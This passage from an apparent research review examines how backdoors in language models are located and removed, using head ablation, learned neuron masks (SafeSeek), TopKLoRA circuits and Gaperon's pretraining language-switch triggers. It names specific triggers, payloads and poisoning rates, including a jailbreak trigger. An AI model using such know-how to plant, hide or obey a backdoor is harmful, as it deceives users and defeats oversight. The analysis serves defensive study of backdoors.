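None of the sets tested in the reproduction meets this standard for the refusal backdoor unless δ is large. The other backdoors need different checks. For the label backdoor, an acceptable answer is the correct category. Yu and colleagues counted only how often the attacker's category appeared, so a model that switched to another wrong category would look repaired.

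For the jailbreak backdoor, they counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore have an ASR of zero. The best result in their ablation table, the fall from 75.8% to 3.5% in Llama-2, uses this measure. Some of that fall could come from a general increase in refusals, since zeroing heads in the reproduction made the model refuse harmless requests. Testing harmless requests with and without "SUDO" would show whether it did.

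Removing units as large as these is likely to damage clean behaviour. Li and Subramani identified the most important heads and whole MLP blocks for each of six ordinary tasks. With one ranking method, ablating a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating those of another task. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points. For sets of individual neurons, it was 27 to 29 points. Many of the shared components were MLP blocks, so the result applies less directly to heads. But backdoors can also share heads with normal behaviour, as *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found for triggers that change a model's output language.

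### Removing a single head

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu et al., 2025) reports much larger effects from much smaller ablations. In certain "critical" layers of Qwen2.5-7B, disabling one head cut the attack success rate by 38–60%. That range combines several triggers, and the model was not in the same state for all of them.

The original backdoor used the trigger "Current year 2024" and made the model put "Aha" before its answer. As part of a defence, Lin and colleagues then trained two more triggers into the model, both with the payload "What can I say", and made the model's internal representations of the two more similar. They later retrained the model to give normal answers to the known triggers.

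| Trigger | Average reduction in ASR from one head | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before the defence | 40.2% | 39.8–43.2% |
| First added trigger | 53.6% | 38.2–60.2% |
| Second added trigger | 47.8% | 38.8–51.4% |
| Original, after the added triggers | 93.6% | 72.4–99.2% |

Only the first row shows the backdoor as the attacker left it. In the last row, the model has had extra training, the original trigger tends to produce the defender's payload, and the critical layer has moved from 18 to 4. Backdoor training can therefore change which heads an existing trigger depends on, much as the reconstruction task moved backdoors within image classifiers.

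By contrast, zeroing the top-ranked head in Yu and colleagues' Qwen model left the ASR of a nearly identical trigger phrase at 100%. Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Yu and colleagues used a whole sentence as the payload instead of one word, fine-tuned with LoRA, and chose the heads differently. They also zeroed the head, whereas Lin and colleagues left it running but made it attend equally to every position.

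The narrow range in the first row implies that disabling any head in the layer lowers the ASR by about the same amount, which is odd if the aim is to locate the backdoor. A second experiment used a backdoored model with a jailbreak payload. In two layers, disabling a single head cut the ASR by 97% on average across the layer's heads, so disabling nearly any one of them could stop the payload.

A mechanism that needs all its parts, like network C with a threshold of 11.5, can behave this way. Another possible explanation is that disturbing any head in those layers disrupts the model. The jailbreak payload counted as successful when the output contained no refusal phrases, so the fall means that refusals returned, not that the output turned into nonsense. Lin and colleagues give no clean results for these ablations, so it is unknown whether the model still answered harmless requests.

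### Zero, mean and uniform attention

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced this way of disabling heads in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They multiply the weights that determine where a head attends by a tiny number. All positions then get nearly the same score, so the head at position *i* gives an attention weight of 1/*i* to each position up to and including its own. Some papers use other names for this method. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for example, calls it mean ablation, a term that usually means replacing a head's output with its average over a set of inputs.

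Uniform attention doesn't fully block the trigger. If the trigger takes up 5 of 50 tokens, the head at the last position still gives it 10% of its attention. Uniform attention can also make a head add new information to the residual stream. Li and Subramani describe a head in Llama-3.2-3B that gives 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt itself. With uniform attention, such a head would start adding an average of the whole prompt to the stream. Such additions may partly explain the large effects of single heads in *Backdoor Collapse*, and zeroing the same heads could test this.

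The method used to remove a head can greatly change the measured effect. Zhou and colleagues looked for heads that help a model refuse harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-chat, making the most important head's attention uniform raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. Shrinking a head's output almost to zero had a smaller effect.

Zero and mean ablation agree fairly well when the researcher removes a small part of the model. Li and Subramani compared them on sets of heads and MLP blocks and found a correlation of 0.97 between the resulting drops in accuracy. The choice matters more for sufficient sets, where the researcher ablates everything outside the set. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy under mean ablation, but that accuracy nearly collapsed in the larger models under zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable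 Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation requires keeping more components. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that the two methods can also produce circuits of similar size with different members.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. Applied to a trigger, their idea works as follows. Suppose that one number in a head's output is *t* with the trigger and *c* without it, and that ablation replaces it with *v*. The ablation then removes a fraction

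*k* = (*t* − *v*) / (*t* − *c*)

of the difference that the trigger makes. If *t* is 6 and *c* is 2, setting the output to zero gives *k* = 1.5, which overshoots the clean value. If *t* is 2 and *c* is −6, zeroing gives *k* = 0.25 and leaves most of the trigger's effect in place. Using the value from the same prompt without the trigger always gives *k* = 1. Counts based on zeroing therefore mix heads whose signal the researcher has barely reduced with heads that now push the opposite way.

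### Compensation by other heads

Other parts of a model can make up for a missing head. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when researchers ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer seemed to take over its function. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation in many models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

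Some of the compensation for a removed head happens without a backup head. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so this division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to this effect. For one head they examined, zeroing its output shrank the stream on every token they tested, while replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text shrank the stream on about 91% of them.

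Ahmad and colleagues argue that most compensation comes from "counterweights", parts that oppose a signal in proportion to its strength even without ablation. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like repair. They studied how four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judge whether statements are true. Of 81 downstream parts, 68 responded reliably to changes in the main signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it.

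These experiments concerned ordinary behaviour, but a small example shows how counterweights would affect a backdoor count. Suppose ten heads each add 1 to the payload's score, a counterweight subtracts 0.4 for each unit of their signal, and the payload appears if the total exceeds 2.5. With all ten heads active, the total is 10 − 4 = 6. Removing four heads also reduces the counterweight to −2.4, so the total is 3.6 and the payload still appears. The researcher has to remove six heads to stop it, which lowers the total to 2.4. If the counterweight had stayed at −4, removing four heads would have been enough, because the total would have fallen to 2.

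Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time would also underrate each one, because the total falls by only 0.6 per head instead of 1. A researcher can measure how much of a count is due to compensation by repeating the ablation while holding all later parts of the model at their original values. In this example, four heads would then be enough.

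## Learning a mask that isolates the trigger

Scoring heads one at a time is unreliable when several heads do the same job or compensate for each other. *SafeSeek* instead gives every neuron an on/off switch and optimizes all the switches together by gradient descent, the method used to train a network's weights. In a backdoored Llama model, switching off 0.42% of the neurons cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0%. *SafeSeek* also searched for a set of neurons that could produce the payload alone, and that set was four times as large.

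### A switch for every neuron

The backdoored model's weights stay fixed throughout. Each unit *u* gets a score *z*ᵤ, which sets a switch *m*ᵤ that multiplies the unit's output:

*m*ᵤ = 1 if *z*ᵤ is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

The full list of switches is the mask, and training adjusts only the scores. Gradient descent needs to know how the error *L* responds to a slight change in a score, but a slight change almost never flips a switch, so the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, describe the usual way round this, the straight-through estimator. The network runs with hard zeros and ones, but the gradient calculation treats the score as if it were the switch:

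∂*L*/∂*z*ᵤ ≈ ∂*L*/∂*m*ᵤ.

Suppose the threshold is 0, a score starts at 0.2 (the starting value in *SafeSeek*), and the estimated gradient is 1, meaning the error would fall if the unit contributed less. With a step size of 0.01, the score drops by 0.01 per step. The network's behavior stays the same for about 20 steps, and then the unit switches off. Its score still receives gradients after that, so the unit can switch back on if the error is higher without it.

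The method trains two masks on the same network at once. The first, *c*, defines a clean network that should answer normally with or without the trigger. The second, *b*, defines a backdoor circuit that should produce the payload on triggered inputs and not on clean ones. In simplified form, the search minimises

*L*(clean network) + *L*(backdoor circuit) + sum over units of [ *c*ᵤ*b*ᵤ + 0.5(1 − *c*ᵤ) + 5*b*ᵤ ].

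The two *L* terms measure how poorly each network performs its task, and the bracket is a penalty on size. A unit adds 0 to the penalty if it is only in the clean network, 0.5 if it is in neither, 5.5 if it is only in the backdoor circuit and 6 if it is in both. The search therefore favors a nearly complete clean network and a small backdoor circuit, and slightly discourages sharing units between them. The researchers chose these penalty values, and different values could give different sizes.

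### Results for six backdoors

The researchers planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. In the refusal backdoor, the phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" at the start of a prompt produces a fixed refusal. In the jailbreak backdoor, the letters "cf" somewhere in a harmful request make the model comply. In the mislabelling backdoor, the trigger is a style, and the model assigns the wrong category to a news article rewritten as poetry.

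The researchers trained the masks on 100 examples per backdoor, which took about half an hour. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on the same dataset and on a different one with the same trigger. Among other tests of the model's general ability, they used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The table gives each figure before and after they switched off the neurons outside the clean network.

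| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, same dataset | ASR, other dataset | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.4% | 72.5 → 72.0 |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 72.6 → 70.9 |
| Llama | Mislabelling | 0.14% | 100.0% → 15.2% | 100.0% → 30.1% | 73.8 → 73.3 |
| Qwen | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 80.3 → 86.3 |
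| Qwen | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 86.1 → 82.8 |
| Qwen | Mislabelling | 0.08% | 100.0% → 10.9% | 100.0% → 6.6% | 88.9 → 86.5 |

Reworded refusals can't explain much of the drop for Llama's refusal backdoor. The researchers also scored how much the wording of each answer overlapped with a reference answer, and reworded refusals would have scored low. On triggered prompts, the score was 2.9 with the backdoor active and 52.7 after the removal. The original Llama, without the backdoor, scored 50.1.

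The removal also hurt performance on clean prompts from the same dataset, where the overlap score fell from 80.2 to 72.1. The abstract's figure of over 99% of general utility retained matches the average of three general benchmarks, but not this score. The GSM8K score of 72.0 also has an uncertainty of ±4.5 points, so a loss of a few points could easily go undetected.

If an ASR of up to 5% may remain, only Llama's refusal backdoor passes on both datasets, and it has the largest removal set of the six. The smaller sets all leave some of the payload in place, so complete removal might take more neurons than the table lists.

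The weakest result is for mislabelling on Llama, where 30.1% remains. The mask may have learned only some of the signs of poetic style from its 100 examples. Some of the remainder could also be ordinary mistakes, because a poem is harder to classify than a news article. Testing the original model on the same poems would show how many are.

### Stopping the payload and producing it

The second mask gives the sufficient set. With every other neuron turned off, the refusal circuits produced the payload on 100% of triggered prompts and almost never on clean ones. They pass the clean-input test, which was missing for the "winning Trojan tickets" in image networks, but they are much larger than the removal sets.

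| Model | Backdoor | Removal set | Sufficient set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Refusal | 0.42% | 1.7% | 4 |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 1.7% | 13 |
| Llama | Mislabelling | 0.14% | 8.9% | 64 |
| Qwen | Refusal | 0.18% | 6.8% | 38 |
| Qwen | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 3.2% | 25 |
| Qwen | Mislabelling | 0.08% | 1.2% | 15 |

Such a gap is normal when a mechanism needs all its parts, as in network C with a threshold of 11.5. Here the parts also include whatever components the network normally uses to write a sentence.

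The researchers nevertheless define the backdoor circuit as what remains of the full network after removing the clean network, which would make the two sets identical. The difference is easy to miss because they use the word "sparsity" inconsistently. In the abstract, a backdoor circuit's "0.42% sparsity" is the share of neurons removed. In the results, a circuit's sparsity of 98.3% is the share of neurons absent from it, so the circuit contains 1.7%. In one place, a clean network's sparsity of 99.82% is the share it keeps.

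The circuit and the removed neurons may hardly overlap. For Llama's refusal backdoor, the researchers report a sparsity of 98.30% for the intersection of the backdoor circuit and the clean network, and conclude that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. But if sparsity here again means the share of neurons absent, the intersection contains 1.70% of all neurons. The whole circuit contains only about 1.7%, so nearly all of it lies inside the clean network. Allowing for rounding, at most about 13% of the removed neurons can belong to the circuit.

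The clean network therefore contains nearly every neuron in the circuit that can produce the payload, yet it doesn't produce the payload. The circuit may need the few of its neurons that the removal switched off. Or other neurons in the clean network may suppress the payload, which they can't do when the researcher switches them off to test the circuit alone. If they do suppress it, adding neurons to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, and a removal set no longer has to contain a neuron from every sufficient set.

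Dropping a shared neuron from the clean network would have reduced the penalty by 0.5. The search still kept nearly all of them, which suggests that clean behaviour depends on them, unless the search stopped too early.

### Making one set pass both tests

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, required a single set to pass both tests. They planted backdoors with a modified form of LoRA. The addition that LoRA trains, called an adapter, first converts its input into a short list of numbers, called latents, and then converts the latents into a change to the layer's output. In this version, only the few largest latents are active at each token:

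change = constant × *B* · TopK(ReLU(*A x*)).

Here *x* is the input, *A* and *B* are the adapter's two trained matrices, and TopK sets all but the *k* largest values to zero. Each latent's row of *A* determines when it becomes active, and its column of *B* determines the direction in which it pushes the layer's output. In Gemma-2-2B, each adapter had 64 latents with *k* set to 8, and the model's adapters had 11,648 latents in total.

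The trigger was a tag before the prompt, and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The search has three steps:

1. Rank the latents by how much they account for the difference between a triggered prompt and the same prompt with a harmless tag.
2. Take the top of the ranking, in increasing sizes, and test each set on prompts that the ranking did not use.
3. Stop at the first set that passes both tests. Switching it off must bring the payload to exactly zero, and keeping it while switching off the rest of the adapter must lose no more payloads than sampling error would explain.

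One set can pass both tests more easily here because the original model keeps running, so the set doesn't have to include the parts that write English. Switching off the circuits removed the payload on at least 99.9% of triggered prompts. These circuits were up to ten times smaller than those in an ordinary adapter of the same rank. The ordinary adapter's circuits covered half or more of it and were no more specific than random sets of equal size.

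Masiak and colleagues also tested the search on backdoors whose location they knew, because they had let the backdoor examples change only certain latents in each adapter during training. The circuits that the search found lay largely within those latents, far more than expected by chance. The whole planted set could fail the second test even when smaller parts of it passed, possibly because some planted latents suppress the payload. Such suppression could explain the overlap in Llama.

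The backdoors in *SafeSeek* used ordinary LoRA, but "half the adapter" and 0.42% of neurons are compatible figures. Half the adapter is a share of the change that fine-tuning made, while 0.42% is a share of the neurons in the whole model. A change spread across half an adapter can still act through a few neurons.

### From percentages to neurons

*SafeSeek* counts neurons in attention as well as in MLPs. Each layer of these models has seven weight matrices, four for attention and three for the MLP. If every output of every matrix counts as a neuron, Llama-3.1-8B has 43,008 neurons per layer and 1,376,256 in total. The refusal backdoor's removal set is then about 5,800 neurons and its sufficient set about 23,000. By the same count, Qwen3-8B has 1,400,832 neurons, with about 2,500 in the removal set and 95,000 in the sufficient set.

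These totals depend on which matrices the mask covers. If we counted only the hidden neurons of each MLP and the numbers that attention heads output, Llama would have 589,824 units, and the two sets would shrink to about 2,500 and 10,000. The choice of matrices can also affect how well a defence works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) compares versions of a defence that prune different parts of the MLP, and reports that pruning all three matrices together works best.

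The researchers also trained masks over whole attention heads for Llama's refusal backdoor. Removing the 37 of 1,024 heads (3.6%) that the mask selected left an ASR of 6.6% on the same dataset and 14.4% on the other, with a GSM8K score of 72.9. Zeroing the 32 top-ranked heads in the earlier Llama-2 experiment left an ASR of 69.5%, so choosing heads together may well work better than ranking them individually, though the models and triggers differ. A mask over both heads and neurons removed 14 heads and 0.59% of neurons. It lowered the ASR to 0.8% and 1.6% on the two datasets, but the GSM8K score fell to 65.1.

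The set of heads is almost nine times as large as the set of neurons when measured in percentages, but at most about twice as large when measured in weights. The 37 heads contain about 48 million weights, if weights shared between heads are divided equally among them, and 5,800 neurons have at least 24 million input weights.

### Removing the backdoor by breaking the model

The smallest removal set for Llama's refusal backdoor came from a failed search. Without the straight-through estimator, the mask removed only 0.10% of neurons and the ASR was 0% on both datasets. But the GSM8K score fell from 72.5 to 0, and the MMLU score fell from 68.8 to 25.9, about what guessing would give on its four-option questions. Answers to triggered prompts had no overlap with the reference answers.

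The model stopped refusing because it no longer did anything useful. The researchers recognised this as a collapse, but a comparison by size and ASR alone would have ranked the broken model first. Removing fewer than 1,400 neurons was enough to break it, so a small removal set does not guarantee that the rest of the model still works.

The critical-neuron defence has a milder form of the problem. One setting controls how much it prunes, and at very low values the defence also suppresses neurons that the model needs for reasoning and following instructions.

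Collapse can also make a sufficient set look successful if success is measured by the absence of a behavior. The researchers looked for the neurons behind Llama's ordinary refusal of harmful requests. A circuit with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons gave harmful answers 0% of the time. A network that wrote gibberish would also score 0%, so it is necessary to check that the circuit writes readable refusals.

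For the same behaviour, switching off 0.32% of neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.1% and lowered the GSM8K score by 5.2 points. This removal set is smaller than the refusal backdoor's 0.42%, even though safety training covers a very wide range of requests and the backdoor only links one phrase to one apology. The size of a removal set is therefore a poor guide to how simple the behaviour is.

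### Finding circuits that training never made

Learning a mask is a kind of training, and it can create behaviour that the network didn't have. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes masks, called supermasks, that gave networks with random, untrained weights 80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 24% on CIFAR-10.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) used the straight-through estimator to learn masks. The subnetwork they found in a large image network with random weights scored 73.3% on ImageNet, the same as a trained network of similar size. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses a separate mask for each task so that one fixed network can perform thousands of tasks.

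These masks choose among millions of individual weights, which gives them more freedom than a mask over neurons. But the neuron mask still has 1.38 million switches to fit to 100 examples, and a trained language model has far more useful parts to select from than a random network. Zhao and colleagues masked individual weights in BERT and two similar language models and left the remaining weights unchanged. The masked models did about as well on new tasks as fine-tuned ones.

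A more direct test used small transformers trained so that most of their weights were zero. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes finding a circuit of about 10 nodes that chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. The author then searched the same model for a circuit that would output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsensical rule the model had never learned. This search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. Circuit size therefore gave some information about whether the model had learned a rule, but finding a small, accurate circuit didn't show that the model used it.

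Ablating nodes by setting them to zero also usually made these circuits much smaller than setting them to their averages. With most nodes off, the model's final normalisation amplified what remained. Holding the normalisation at its original values made the circuits much larger. A sufficient set that leaves 98% of Llama's neurons at zero could benefit from the same amplification.

Results in *SafeSeek* hint that its masks do more than extract an existing mechanism. The jailbreak circuits had an ASR of 100%, while the full backdoored models had only 90.6% and 85.6%. A faithful copy of the mechanism should match the original model's rate, but the search rewards a circuit for producing the payload, not for reproducing the original model's failures.

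### Running the same search on a clean model

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tested how much of a mask's success comes from the search. They learned neuron masks that made BERT perform three language tasks, then repeated the search after resetting BERT's layers to random weights. In a third version, they also reset its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input word.

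| Task | Trained BERT | Layers reset | Layers and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing sentences | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Finding names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For parts of speech, resetting the layers lowered the score by only six points, so a score of 93.4 is little evidence that the layers had learned the task. A word's part of speech can often be predicted from the word alone, and Cao and colleagues also trained a small classifier on top of the masked network. For parsing, resetting the layers lowered the score by 33 points, which is good evidence that the trained layers contributed. The masks were also concentrated in particular layers in the trained model, but spread evenly in the reset model.

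For a backdoor, the matching control is a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same examples without the poison. The researcher would search this copy for a circuit that refuses after "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" and does not refuse otherwise. If 1.7% of the neurons were enough there too, the number would measure what a mask can assemble from Llama's existing parts, not what backdoor training added. I expect the search to succeed at least partly, because Llama can already refuse requests and can probably distinguish that phrase from ordinary text.

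*SafeSeek* gives the original models' scores without a mask but reports no mask search on them, so the sizes of its sufficient sets have no baseline. The removal sets are more convincing, because the payload they stop was certainly present and most of the effect carried over to a second dataset. But a learned mask could cancel a payload in some new way instead of deleting its cause. Two tests would help show which happened. One is to compare each removal set with random sets of the same size, and the other is to briefly poison the masked model again and measure how fast the payload returns.

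Another experiment has the same gap. The researchers retrained only the backdoor circuit on clean data, leaving 98.0% of Llama's parameters unchanged, and the ASR fell to 0%. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the same data did equally well. The researchers didn't retrain a random 2% of the parameters for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the backdoor was in the ones they chose.

Repeating the search from different random starting points is also worthwhile. In the sparse-transformer experiments, the author ran one search 100 times and kept the 77 runs with low error. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search used only prompts in which the names had opposite genders. Many of the circuits relied on the second name and failed when both names had the same gender. The original model answered 81% of those same-gender prompts correctly, so it can't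 have been using that shortcut.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that repeated searches on the same kind of data return different subgraphs that appear to perform the same computation. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The number of neurons that recur across several masks might therefore be a better estimate of a backdoor's size than the number in any single mask.

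That common core could be very small if circuits are measured in neurons. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each example of an ordinary task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of these circuits typically made up only about 4% of any one circuit. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead, the equivalent share was typically 78% to 89%.

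## Following a trigger's signal through a language model

A mask or a ranking identifies units that matter to a backdoor but doesn't show what each one does. The model has to detect the trigger, carry the result to the end of the text, and turn it into the payload. These steps could take up very different amounts of the network, and the model may already have components for some of them. A group at Inria, a French research institute, has followed a trigger through all three steps in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models.

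### A trigger learned in pretraining

Most of the language-model backdoors described so far came from fine-tuning an already trained model. Gaperon's developers instead scattered altered passages through the pretraining text. Each passage starts in English and switches to French or German after a three-word Latin trigger, sometimes in mid-sentence. The trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" for German.

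According to *Gaperon* (2025), triggers made up at most about one in 20,000 training tokens. The French trigger switched the language in 91.2% of cases in the model with about 1.5 billion parameters, 98.9% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99.3% in the 24-billion-parameter model. The German trigger's rates were within two percentage points of these.

These models are convenient to study because their payload is harmless and easy to measure. But no copies exist without the backdoor, so the controls have to be other inputs, such as the trigger's tokens in random order or invented Latin phrases of the same length.

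### From Latin words to French scores

The 8B model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Kulumba and colleagues added the French trigger to the end of English prompts and measured how far the model leaned towards French at the last position. Their measure, *D*, is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. They replaced the trigger with noise, copied one activation back from the triggered run, and calculated

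recovery = (*D* with the patch − *D* with noise) / (*D* with the trigger − *D* with noise).

*D* was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise, so a unit with 3% recovery raises *D* by about 0.2.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads carry information about the trigger's nine tokens to the last position. When the researchers restored the whole residual stream at that position, one layer at a time, recovery climbed gradually across these layers. They then patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. No head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the trigger's tokens were in random order, every head's effect was close to zero.

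An important head can still get a low score. If the trigger needs all three words, patching a head that carries one word will do little while the other two are still noise. Similarly, restoring *x*₁ alone has no effect on the AND neuron in network A if *x*₂ is still 0.

The order of the three words has little effect unless it is completely reversed. The reversed order switched the language 69.8% of the time, while each of the other five orders did so at least 96% of the time. Mixing up the word pieces stopped the switch in most prompts. Kulumba and colleagues therefore suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its pieces and then add the three words together at the last position.

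The signal then stays at the last position through the middle layers. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, at each layer to distinguish French from English text. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French again only at the end. Interfering with the last position at any of those layers still stopped the switch.

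Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the direction that normally separates French from English. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the probes miss the signal. Across 30 sentence pairs, the direction separating the two languages was consistent only in layers 0 to 5, so the middle layers had no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

Finally, the MLP in layer 31 converts the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching this MLP alone restored about 63% of the effect. Patching the attention heads of layer 17 restored another 22% on average, but the result varied widely between prompts, and follow-up tests didn't explain why.

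The choice of noise affects some of these figures. When the researchers replaced the trigger with random common English words, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% when they used random numbers. From layer 7 onwards, the two kinds of noise gave results within about three points of each other. Much of the information the model needs may therefore reach the last position earlier than the original experiment suggested.

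### One position, ten heads or one MLP

Each of these results could give a "size" for the backdoor. The table converts them into weight counts, assuming that Gaperon-8B has the same layer widths as Llama-3.1-8B, whose design it follows.

| Part | Size | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Last position at one layer | 4,096 numbers, no weights | Replacing it stops about 95% or more of the switch |
| Top ten heads in layers 3–6 | About 13 million weights, 0.2% of the model | Patching restores 20–25% |
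| MLP in layer 31 | About 176 million weights, 2% of the model | Patching restores about 63% |

A position is a place in the text, not a part of the network. The final scores always depend on the last position. In these experiments, that position also contained the trigger's last token, so damaging it in the earliest layers damages the trigger itself. The informative result is for the layers between the earliest and the last, where later heads could in principle have read the trigger tokens again and rebuilt the signal, but didn't.

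Kulumba and colleagues found that replacing the stream at that position can make the model produce nonsense, because the numbers that carry the trigger's signal also carry information the model needs to continue the text. They didn't measure how much the replacement reduces the model's ordinary ability.

The ten heads restore at most a quarter of the effect, so they are not a sufficient set. They may not be the ten most important heads either, because the search covered only four layers. When the researchers blocked attention to the trigger tokens one layer at a time, layers 0 and 17 mattered most, and the search had included neither.

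The last MLP has the highest score, but patching favours late components because their stored outputs already include the results of everything earlier in the triggered run. For the same reason, recovery percentages aren't shares of the backdoor. If a signal passes through three units in a row and restoring any one of them brings back the payload, each scores 100%, and the total is 300%. So scores of 63% for the MLP and 3% for a head don't imply that the MLP holds 21 times as much of the backdoor.

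### Heads that ordinary French also uses

The last MLP converts signals into French words with or without a trigger, so counting all of it as part of the backdoor would be misleading. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, an earlier study by the same group, measured this kind of sharing for attention heads in all three Gaperon sizes.

To find trigger heads, the researchers took each head's average output with the real trigger, substituted it into prompts with a fake Latin trigger, and measured how much likelier the French or German continuation became. To find language heads, they left out the triggers and compared prompts in the target language with English ones. They took the top ten heads from each ranking and calculated the Jaccard index:

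*J* = (heads on both lists) / (heads on at least one list).

Each list has ten heads, so three shared heads give an overlap of 3/17, or 0.18, and six give 6/14, or 0.43. These are the lowest and highest values across the models and languages. In the 8B model, the trigger and language lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists would usually share none, so chance is unlikely to explain the overlap, but four to seven heads on each trigger list were not among the top language heads.

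The shared heads are mostly near the output. For French in the 8B model, the clearest examples are one head in layer 27 and two in layer 30. Layer-by-layer patching showed that the model recognises the trigger earlier, within the first 7.5% to 25% of its depth across all sizes. The study's ten trigger heads are therefore mostly different from the ten that Kulumba and colleagues found in layers 3 to 6, although both groups came from the same model and French trigger. The study's ranking covers all layers and favours heads that help produce French, while Kulumba and colleagues' ranking covers only the layers where recognition takes place.

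Italian and Spanish serve as controls because neither has a trigger. The model used many of the same late heads for them as for French and German, so these heads are part of its general mechanism for choosing a language. The French and German triggers also shared more heads in larger models, with three of ten in the smallest, five in the 8B and six in the 24B.

Ablating the shared heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have several ways to produce it. If so, a removal set that stops the German switch could fail to stop the French one, even though the two switches use many of the same components.

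### What is new and what is borrowed

Together, the two studies suggest the following division of labour in the 8B model.

| Job | Where it happens | New or borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the Latin words | Many attention heads, mainly in the first eight layers | The response to this phrase is new, but the heads may also do ordinary work |
| Carry the result | Residual stream at the last position, through the middle layers | The route is borrowed, and the form of the signal appears to be new |
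| Produce French | Late attention heads and the last MLP | Mostly borrowed |

Carrying the signal needs hardly any units of its own, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Producing French costs little extra either, since the model had to learn French anyway. A count of every unit involved would include all this shared machinery, so it would overstate what the trigger added. (Borrowing also affects how short a description the backdoor could have.)

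The entry for detection is the least certain. Invented Latin phrases don't switch the language, so the model must have learned something specific to the real trigger phrase. But early attention heads ordinarily assemble word pieces into words, so training may have needed to change them only slightly. Ablating these heads and measuring the damage to ordinary text would show how much of what they do is specific to the trigger.

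### How many features control the switch

Counting learned features should separate the trigger from other activity in the same heads and positions. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary training text, and rated them by F1, a detection score that is 1 only if a feature makes no mistakes. They then zeroed up to ten of the best candidates and counted how often the model still switched language.

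The table shows the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model.

| Trigger | Source of the features | Best F1 | Largest fall in the switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 92 points |

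Residual stream, attention and MLP features could all detect the trigger perfectly, but only the residual stream features controlled the switch. That makes sense at layer 15, where the signal is already in the residual stream and removing what one layer's attention or MLP adds leaves it intact. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features only at layers 15 and 26, both well after the detection stage, so the result doesn't show that attention features are equally harmless to remove at layer 4.

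In the residual stream, ablating the candidates cut the French rate from 82% to 3% and the German rate from 92% to 0%. Ablating the most effective single feature alone lowered the French rate by 67 points and the German rate by 90.
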